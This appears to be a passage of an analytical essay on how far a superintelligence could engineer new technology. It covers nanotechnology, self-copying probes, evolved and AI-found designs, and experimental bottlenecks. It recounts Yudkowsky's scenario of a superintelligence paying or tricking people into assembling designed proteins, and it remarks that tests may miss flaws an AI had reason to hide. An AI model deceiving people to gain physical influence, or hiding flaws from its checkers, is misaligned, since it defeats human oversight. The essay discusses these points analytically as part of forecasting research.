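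Drexler favours a different route. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he returns to a plan he published in 1981, in which engineers first design protein machines and then use them to build stiffer ones. He thinks that AI's recent success at designing proteins has removed the obstacle that held this plan up for 40 years. He also says that several more generations of materials and devices must follow the proteins. One advantage of the direct route, according to Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026), is that a microscope can in principle build a three-dimensional object as it goes, whereas a ribosome makes a chain that must then fold.

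### How much a failed example should count

Defenders of molecular manufacturing had two replies to its poor record before 2025. One was that the failure of a particular design doesn't refute the whole class. Diamond is one of a huge number of materials, and there are many possible tools besides one that uses germanium atoms to place carbon. A superintelligence might choose something nobody has thought of.

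The other reply was that hardly anyone had tried. The Nanofactory Collaboration values the time and equipment its participants contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or less than $4 million in total. A modern chip factory costs more than 2,500 times as much. The lack of effort is a reasonable explanation for the slow progress, although scientists' reluctance to join is weak evidence about how promising they thought the idea was.

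Critics answer that confidence should fall at least somewhat when a favourite example weakens. People choose their strongest case as an example, so if it fails, their other cases are probably no better. People can also too easily replace each failed example with a new one and remain just as confident.

Both sides can be right, because the size of the drop depends on how many other routes there are. Suppose a technology has ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and losing one route reduces it only to 87%. Now suppose there are only two independent routes, with chances of 50% and 10%. The chance that at least one works is 55%, and losing the better route reduces it to 10%. Someone who says a failed example hardly matters is therefore claiming to know of many good alternatives, and should be able to describe some.

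The same reasoning applies to favorable results. The CBN experiments should raise everyone's confidence in mechanosynthesis, especially that of people who thought the sticky-finger problem was fatal. They should matter less to someone who always expected the chemistry to work but doubted that the factory would. They also show the risk of judging a field by its papers, since the company was making progress that the 2023 review could not easily have covered.

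### Probes that copy themselves

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University, applied exploratory engineering on a much larger scale. In their paper, *Eternity in Six Hours*, they asked what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that the expansion of the universe had not yet carried out of reach. According to Epoch AI's summary, they took an existing design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for dismantling a planet to build solar collectors, and worked through the physics. They concluded that humanity could launch the whole project within decades.

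One design study proposes dismantling Mercury, which is small and close to the Sun, to build solar collectors. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the Sun emits in 78 minutes. Nobody could collect that much sunlight at the start, so the first collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, which would power more mining. One square kilometre of perfect collectors near Mercury would receive about 9 gigawatts. Growing from that to the Sun's entire output would take about 55 doublings, so to finish in 30 years the equipment would have to double roughly every six and a half months.

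Launching the probes would take little energy compared with the Sun's output. Launchers at home would accelerate them, but each probe has to carry fuel to slow down at its destination. To stop from half the speed of light, with exhaust moving at a tenth of the speed of light, a probe must start braking with about 240 times its empty mass. Armstrong and Sandberg considered copying machines as heavy as 500 tonnes and as light as 30 grams, and estimated that probes at this speed could reach about 116 million galaxies. Launching a 500-tonne machine with all its fuel takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in four thousandths of a second, so sending one to each galaxy would take less than a week of the Sun's output.

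The study's conclusion about energy is nearly the same for both probe weights, even though they differ by a factor of 17 million. Exploratory engineering is most convincing when its conclusions hold despite that much uncertainty. But the study assumes that a machine can land on an unfamiliar rock and build a complete copy of itself from what it finds there. Algae copy themselves, but not from bare rock in a vacuum. The study also assumes that the probe will still work after travelling for millions of years, and abundant solar energy would not help if it broke down on the way.

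### A solar industry that doubles in weeks

Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asked how fast solar power could grow on Earth if robots supplied all the labour. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* he starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

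If all the energy goes into making more panels, the total power P grows at the rate

dP/dt = P/τ

where τ is the payback time. The solution is exponential growth with a doubling time of

τ × ln 2

or about 0.69 times the payback time. The panel in Binder's example could therefore double in about a week at best. Present silicon systems take very roughly a year to pay back their energy, so they couldn't double in much less than eight months even if everything else were free.

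To double in three weeks, a solar-powered system would have to generate as much energy as it took to build within 30 days. A square metre of panel with an efficiency of 20%, under average sunlight of 200 watts, produces about 104 MJ in that time. The glass on a square metre of ordinary panel weighs about 8 kg, and making glass takes about 15 MJ per kilogram, so the glass alone would require about 120 MJ. An industry that doubles in weeks would need much thinner and flimsier panels.

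Binder looked for the design with the shortest payback time that could plausibly be built on Earth by known physical methods, allowing for decades of further engineering. The minimum payback time depends on how much material each part of the system needs and how much energy it takes to process that material. Epoch AI summarizes the result as a minimal solar power system that could double on a scale of weeks.

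Allowing for decades of engineering makes this less conservative than a strict exploratory study, and a shortage of energy is only one thing that might slow an industry down. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data about US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy as a whole would double roughly every year. So on Binder's own figures, the rest of the economy would limit growth more than solar power would, at least until robots had rebuilt most of that economy.

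One EA Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That is true, as it would be of any good feasibility study. For example, people might refuse to cover deserts with flimsy panels, and we can't find out whether they will refuse by calculating payback times.

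### Adding assumptions about AI

Epoch AI's essay of July 2026 proposes that more people do this kind of work, with explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI knows of only one public example so far, which is Binder's. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a specific technology and define it concretely. A self-copying probe, for instance, might be a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
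2. State assumptions about the AI systems. These could include how many there are, how fast they think and what robots they control. An analyst might assume systems that can replace any remote worker and that each need the computing power of one H100 chip.
3. Estimate how long those systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The analyst then changes the assumptions to see how the answer changes, for example by assuming that the AI workers are a hundred times faster than people. This could show two people who disagree about nanotechnology whether they disagree about the AI or the chemistry.

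Epoch AI expects some readers to object that others have already forecast what a superintelligent system could engineer. It replies that most forecasts of AI's effects use economic measures, which are a poor guide to particular technologies. Even if we knew that world output would rise a hundredfold, we wouldn't know whether people could upload their brains or travel to the stars. Other forecasters point to fast-breeding organisms such as fruit flies, but it is hard to say whether a robot factory is more like a fruit fly or a car factory. Older design studies avoid both problems but don't specify who is doing the engineering.

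Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such studies by arguing that it is easier to show a plausible route to a technology, given enough resources, than to predict when it will exist. This is a good defence of exploratory engineering but a weaker one of the third step, estimating how long the work would take. A time estimate claims more than feasibility, and forecasters have a poor record on dates. Estimating resources, such as the number of experiments or the tonnes of equipment, would be safer and in some cases just as useful.

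Epoch AI answers the remaining objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, by proposing that analysts model expert-level systems and treat the result as a lower bound. This works well here because exploratory engineering also produces lower bounds. A study of mechanosynthesis could estimate how many new reactions a million AI chemists, each as good as CBN's best, could test in a year with a thousand microscopes. The analyst would need to know how long each placement takes and how often a new tool design fails, both of which CBN's staff could measure today.

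## What machine-made designs have shown so far

Engineers like Drexler work out their designs themselves, but computers can also search for designs. Some of the designs computers have found since the 1990s have looked very strange to engineers. These designs offer a small test of the claim that people could neither foresee nor recognise a superintelligence's machines. For each one, we can ask whether experts foresaw it, whether they could explain it afterwards, how they checked it and how far it outperformed human designs.

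### A circuit and an antenna

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip that software can rewire. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock, which an engineer would normally use to time the tones. A program began with 50 random circuits, tested each on the real chip and bred new circuits from the best. After a few thousand generations, which took two or three weeks, one circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

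Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary. A few of the others had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also did worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit relied on one particular piece of silicon's electrical side effects, which chip designers normally try to suppress. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of its behaviour.

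This circuit may be the closest real parallel to the air conditioner story. An engineer who saw only its diagram would have said it couldn't work, because the diagram didn't show the effects it needed. But those effects were ordinary physics, and anyone could check the circuit by playing it two tones.

A team at NASA's Ames Research Center used a similar method to design an antenna for three small satellites that flew in 2006. Their program bent a virtual wire in different ways and calculated how well each shape would transmit. The best design looks like a bent paper clip. A pair of the evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, the team evolved a replacement in about a month. Nobody can give a simple reason for each bend in the wire, but engineers can predict the antenna's performance with the standard equations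 for radio waves, and the team measured that performance before launch.

### Layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

The gravitational-wave detector LIGO splits a laser beam between two arms 4 km long and measures tiny changes in their lengths as a wave passes. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. There are more than 100 million ways to arrange just ten mirrors and beam splitters, too many to optimise one at a time.

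They got round this with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, each of which can be anything from almost perfectly reflective to transparent. Making a mirror transparent effectively removes it, so a program can turn one layout into another by small adjustments. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 numbers to adjust. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor. The designs improved in jumps, with long periods of little progress before the program found a new technique.

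The program found more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, in simulation. Krenn and colleagues first tuned Voyager's settings for each type of signal, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. The best designs were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive at their strongest frequencies. For signals from merging neutron stars, the average gain was a factor of 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same signal from 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it can search about 69 times the volume of space.

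Krenn and colleagues could explain several of the designs after simplifying them. One general-purpose design relies partly on a light-filtering method that physicists had already proposed. Another, for supernovae, bounces light off 10-gram mirrors that move under the light's pressure, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold. The team considers this a new generalisation of a known effect. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three they studied in detail, and gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler version.

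Nobody has built any of these detectors. The search also exposed two weaknesses in testing by simulation. When the physicists checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program produced useless designs with very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The simplified designs also had far too much noise from heat in the mirrors, which the search had left out, so the team had to optimise them again with a minimum distance of 5 metres between mirrors instead of 10 cm.

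Later work has made the search faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Krenn and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, and used the simulator itself to check the network's suggestions. Within hours, this method found better designs than direct optimisation did in five days. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes a program that optimises detectors for particular scientific goals, still within limits that people set.

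### Chips and algorithms

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University designs radio chips in a similar way. Engineers usually build the metal parts of these chips from familiar shapes such as coils and straight lines. The Princeton group divides the area into small squares, each with or without metal, and trains a neural network to predict how any pattern will affect a radio signal. A search program can then try a huge number of patterns quickly. The group has made and measured several of the resulting chips, including an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 GHz. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the shapes and that some designs don't work until a human corrects them.

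People may not need to give up familiar shapes entirely. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a recent paper from the group on amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive".

A grid of 64 by 64 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, patterns of metal. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes a layout in seconds, using a grid of this size with two layers of copper. The reported average error of 0.77 decibels is based on a second neural network's predictions, not on measurements of finished boards.

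AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. A person supplies a simple working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new version.
2. Language models look at earlier versions and their scores, and suggest changes.
3. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
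4. The system keeps the promising versions and repeats the process.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from 1969, needed 49. One of AlphaEvolve's developers told VentureBeat that the team was surprised that it outdid an earlier DeepMind system built specially for this problem. Mathematicians can check the answer exactly by multiplying out the terms. The saving is only 2%, but it compounds when a program splits a large grid into smaller ones. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers splits this way six times, so the new method needs (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as the old one, or about 12% fewer.

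On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve's results at Google were useful but modest. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power. Another change made an important part of AI training 23% faster, which reduced the Gemini model's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a Google AI chip, though Novikov and colleagues report that other design software had independently found the same unnecessary bits.

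A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) made stronger claims. Chief scientist Jeff Dean wrote that the system had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The company doesn't say how much the circuit saves, so outsiders can't judge how remarkable it is. It does report that AlphaEvolve suggested quantum computing circuits that had a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

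These systems still need a lot of human help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search method itself is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

Much larger gains are possible when the starting program is poor. Anthropic gives its models code for training a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The company reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, though it both designed the task and measured the results. These gains also differ from AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement, which was to code that experts had already tuned.

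### Protein folding as a test of a forecast

The shape a protein folds into largely determines what the protein does. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might gain influence over the physical world. It would solve the protein folding problem well enough to design proteins for particular jobs, then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order. Someone it had paid or tricked would mix the resulting proteins, which would assemble into primitive molecular machinery.

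CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, is a good test of protein structure prediction. Teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. It could only predict structures and was not a superintelligence.

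AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky's view that predicting protein structures was possible, and suggests that it took far less intelligence than the scenario might lead a reader to expect. In the 1990s, theorists showed that simplified versions of the folding problem are so hard in the worst case that no known method can solve every case quickly. This result did not limit how well a superintelligence could predict the structures of natural proteins, because natural proteins are not the worst case.

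The success also supports people who stress the need for data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, rather than deriving the shapes from the laws of physics. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes the system's strength to this narrow, specialised data. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, replacing the collection would cost about $17 billion.

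The forecast is hard to score because it had no date and Yudkowsky didn't claim that only a superintelligence could solve the problem. His scenario also required designing proteins for particular jobs, which is harder than predicting the shape of a known protein. Six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built the molecular machinery that came next in his scenario.

### How often designed proteins work

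Protein design has also progressed quickly. The usual task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that 16% of its Chai-2 model's antibody designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, compared with under 0.1% for earlier computational methods. BindCraft, a free program for designing smaller binders, had laboratory success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target.

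General AI models can now run these specialised programs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed protein binders for 15 targets. The models chose where each binder should attach, ran publicly available design programs and picked the best candidates, with almost no human help after the first instructions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful binder.

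Anthropic compares this with a typical success rate of 10–15%. Such averages depend heavily on the mix of targets, and nobody ran a simple script with the same programs and computing power, so it's hard to say how much Claude's judgement contributed. The comparison for a protein called RBX1 is better because other designers had competed to bind the same target. 40% of one model's designs succeeded, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs, and its top-ranked design beat the winning entry.

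The failures were hard to predict. None of the 90 designs meant to bind one smooth, flexible bacterial protein definitely did so. Anthropic doesn't know why the generally stronger model also failed on TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, when the weaker one succeeded.

Enzymes are harder to design than binders. Asimov Press's *AI-Designed Enzymes* explains that design programs learn mostly from static images of proteins, which makes it hard to plan an enzyme's movements. Researchers have had more success improving existing enzymes. Stanford Engineering reports that one group used machine learning and quick tests outside living cells to raise the yield of a drug from 10% to 90%.

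Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have gone further and used AI to write the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team started from. CAS, a publisher of chemical information, considers making and testing such viruses the main barrier to using them as treatments. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must build rises much faster than the computation needed to generate them.

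### Two disputed discoveries

In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The following year Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials.

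In many cases the A-Lab was supposed to make a crystal with two kinds of metal atom in a regular pattern. The critics thought it had probably made an already known crystal, with the metal atoms mixed at random. The two can produce almost identical X-ray patterns. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration that a laboratory could run itself, but accepted that a person could do a better X-ray analysis. The robots could make samples quickly, but the X-ray analysis wasn't good enough to support the claim that the materials were new.

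The second dispute concerns Anthropic's claim in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says this sort of analysis might take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

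Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had also given Claude drafts of his unpublished work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show the company had taken his work. He finds it more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

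NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic accepts that others had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern next to it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. If Mestre is right about the match, a person had already found what the search found, so the search is a good example of speed but not of finding something people couldn't have found.

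### Where the gains are largest

| Design | Did experts foresee it? | Could they explain it? | How did they check it? | Advantage over human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | no | mostly | played it tones | fewer parts, but fragile |
| Satellite antenna | no | only through calculation | simulation, then measurement | 93% efficiency against 38% |
| Detector layouts | some of the tricks | several of them | simulation only | up to 5.3 times as sensitive |
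| Princeton radio chips | no | only through calculation | simulation, then measurement | mainly faster design |
| 4 × 4 multiplication | no | yes | exact algebra | 48 steps against 49 |
| Claude's binders | the general method | partly | weeks of laboratory tests | 27% success against 10–15% |
| A-Lab materials | critics say they were known | yes | automated X-ray analysis | none, according to critics |
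| Viral enzyme system | Mestre says he had found it | not yet | early laboratory work | hours against weeks or months |

Large, well-supported gains mostly come where people can test designs quickly and accurately. Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work when there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a clear goal. Anthropic likewise says most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where checking is relatively fast.

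A good test doesn't guarantee a large gain. AlphaEvolve had a perfect test for its multiplication method but cut only one step out of 49, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. The pattern also partly reflects which tasks people have tried. Novikov and colleagues didn't try AlphaEvolve on tasks that need experiments by hand, so it had no chance to succeed at them.

The successes and failures of narrow systems are both weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Science News' *Have we entered a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery?* describes present AI as especially good at searching a box that scientists define. A superintelligence might choose a different box or invent a better test, so the failures of today's systems don't show what it would be unable to do. Their successes come largely from trying far more designs than a person could, so they are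 little evidence of what better reasoning would add. Researchers are also more likely to publish the searches that worked.

The examples show that known physics allows useful designs that no expert would have drawn, and that experts can often check such a design before they can explain it. But a check can miss flaws in anything it doesn't measure. The detector program found designs that scored well only at the frequencies the physicists were checking, and it had no intention of deceiving anyone. People should be even less confident that a test would catch a flaw that a superintelligence had a reason to hide.

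## How far thinking can replace experiment and time

Most computer searches that have beaten human designers by a wide margin could test designs quickly, but many of the machines discussed in the dispute over superintelligence would need slow tests. A step that faster thinking doesn't shorten is a serial bottleneck, which limits the speed of the whole project.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a shopping trip to show how the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. The trip takes three hours, two on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the trip takes 1.2 hours and is 2.5 times as fast. Even with instant travel, the hour in the shop would remain, so the trip could be at most three times as fast.

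The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. The table applies the formula to projects in which thinking becomes 10,000 times faster.

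| Share of the original time spent on physical steps | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 909 |

The result depends far more on the physical steps than on the speed of thought. But the formula holds the length of those steps fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good thinker would find ways to shorten or skip them.

### Ways to wait less

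Their supplement lists several methods, most of which engineers already use:

- **Reuse old observations.** The answer may already be in data that someone collected for another purpose.
- **Simulate.** AI systems can learn to control robots partly or entirely in simulation.
- **Find a quicker test.** After a disappointing glider in 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tried up to 200 model wings in about two months.
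- **Run many rough tests at once.** If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 independent tests is right 98% of the time.
- **Ask several questions in one experiment.** If exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a microbe, a chemist can identify it with ten mixtures tested at the same time, by putting each chemical into a different combination of mixtures.
- **Build faster apparatus.** Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs separately.
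- **Allow for every answer.** A designer can build a device that works whichever hypothesis is true.

These methods have limits. Averaging twenty-five tests on mice doesn't remove the error caused by differences between mice and people. The mixtures fail if the chemicals in them interfere with one another. A device that allows for one unknown may be cheap, but one that allows for ten independent yes-or-no unknowns must handle 1,024 cases.

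Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that software engineers experiment constantly because it is cheap, while the builders of space probes put great effort into getting everything right before launch. NASA's Webb telescope, for example, unfolded correctly in space at the first attempt, although the failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ruined the mission. But its builders had spent years testing it on the ground, including about 100 days in a vacuum chamber. Their care did more to prevent failed launches than to reduce the need for physical tests.

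### Relativity and the genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of thought getting ahead of experiment is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured the Sun's bending of starlight during the eclipse of May 1919. In their view, the wait didn't hold up any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right.

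Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait for the 1919 eclipse test was three and a half years. Eight years would be the wait from his 1911 prediction, which gave only about half the correct bending of starlight. A German team travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities detained them. Einstein then corrected the figure by theoretical work alone, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than the wait does.

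Old data also helped test Einstein's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A 1913 version of Einstein's theory accounted for only 18 of them, while the final version accounted for all 43. This test needed no new observations, but it relied on astronomers having timed Mercury's passages across the Sun since the 17th century.

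The case also looked less settled at the time than the supplement suggests. In 1917 Charles St John, at Mount Wilson Observatory in California, looked for the slight reddening of sunlight that the theory predicted and didn't find it. He changed his mind in the 1920s.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites. The physics is right, since a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day and an atomic clock can detect a far smaller change. But nobody built an accurate atomic clock or launched a satellite until the 1950s. In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested the theory using a tower 22.5 metres high. They relied on sharply defined gamma rays, which Rudolf Mössbauer had found a way to produce just two years earlier in unrelated experiments. Faster tests of a theory often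 exist, but finding them can depend on other experiments.

GPS is also their example of a design that works whichever answer is correct. They say that its satellites carried two clocks, one of which used Einstein's theory. The physicist Neil Ashby gives a slightly different account, in which a prototype launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock and a device that engineers could switch on to correct it for relativity. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days and found that it ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with the 446.5 that relativity predicted. The precaution was simple because the two hypotheses differed in a single number.

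The supplement offers the Human Genome Project as an example of people working around bottlenecks in a huge project. The project began in 1990, was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and finished in 2003 for about $2.7 billion. The supplement says that most of the mapping happened in the final two years. In fact, researchers went from having sequenced about a tenth of the genome to nine tenths in the roughly 15 months up to mid-2000, and they spent most of the remaining time filling gaps.

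Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a speed-up of only 1.15. Later progress is better evidence for the argument, because new machines cut the cost of sequencing a genome from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000. However, sequencing is unusually easy to speed up, since laboratories can read millions of pieces of DNA at once. About 8% of the genome was so repetitive that researchers couldn't complete it until 2022, when they had machines that read much longer pieces. Learning what the genes do has also been far slower than reading them.

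### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a great mind could learn from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second for about a month and a half. The bits form a grid of 4,194,304. After years of work, people have two leading theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it comes from a simple computer-like process. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits favour the picture theory. By the third grid, people can work out how the objects accelerate.

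Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame.

Counting bits makes this sound reasonable. A single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. It therefore takes at least 20 bits to pick one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and 500 bits could pick one from 2⁵⁰⁰. Even a small photograph contains millions of bits. But a bit only helps to choose between two theories if they give it different probabilities:

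new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A / probability of the data under theory B)

If both theories predict the same pictures, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many pictures arrive. Yudkowsky accepts this rule, and his story illustrates it. After years of brilliant thought, two theories remained, and a few bits of the right new data distinguished between them.

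A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple frames are the wrong data. Suppose that a camera takes 30 frames a second and someone releases the apple at the first. By the second frame it has fallen 5.4 mm, and by the third 21.8 mm. For three positions y₀, y₁ and y₂, separated by a time t,

acceleration = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀)/t²

which gives 9.8 metres per second squared. Three frames are just enough to calculate an acceleration, and a fourth would be necessary to check that it is constant. A webcam also records pixels, so the viewer would still have to work out how large the apple is.

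Many laws fit that one number. The table includes several that titotal suggests, with observations that could help to rule them out.

| Explanation of the fall | What could help to distinguish it from Newton's law |
|---|---|
| The ground exerts the same pull at every height | precise measurements at different heights |
| The camera is in an accelerating rocket | the same measurements |
| A hidden property like electric charge causes the pull | dropping many different materials |
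| Masses attract, but the pull weakens with the cube of distance | comparing the apple with the Moon |
| The frames come from an animation | interacting with the scene |

Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre. Over a one-metre fall, the apple moves only about 50 nanometres further than it would under constant gravity, or 1/20,000 of the width of a one-millimetre pixel. General relativity's corrections to Newton's law are smaller still.

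Filming two apples wouldn't reveal the gravitational attraction between them. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. This would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too low, which doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts, to measure gravitational attraction between objects in 1798.

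Newton's explanation looks extravagant to someone who has seen only the apple, because it requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* defended part of Yudkowsky's claim. One argued that Newton's law seems simpler than Einstein's mainly because people learn it first. Einstein's equation is short for anyone who knows the geometry well, and it also predicts Newton's law as an approximation. This commenter didn't try to defend the three-frame claim. titotal agreed that relativity could be the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including the behaviour of light, but not of three pictures. Another commenter noted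 that the viewer must also infer that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, which takes much more information than the law of gravity.

Yudkowsky said only that the system would think of relativity as a hypothesis, and a mind that knew enough geometry might do so. But an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is true, and titotal is right that the video frames can't show this. A real system would start with libraries of experimental results, as titotal acknowledges. It might find answers there that people have missed, but only to questions that those experiments could settle.

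### When an experiment is faster than a calculation

Even an engineer who knows the right laws may be unable to calculate what they imply. Paul Dirac saw this difficulty in the equations of chemistry, and it grows extremely fast with the number of electrons. An exact solution has to consider every way of arranging the electrons among the available orbitals, which are the states an electron can occupy. With k electrons of each of the two spins and m orbitals, the number of arrangements is

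[m!/(k!(m − k)!)]²

| Electrons, with as many orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 |
| 20 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 10⁵⁸ |

Even a conventional computer built from all of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms could not list the possible arrangements of the 102 electrons in a caffeine molecule, however intelligent its programmer.

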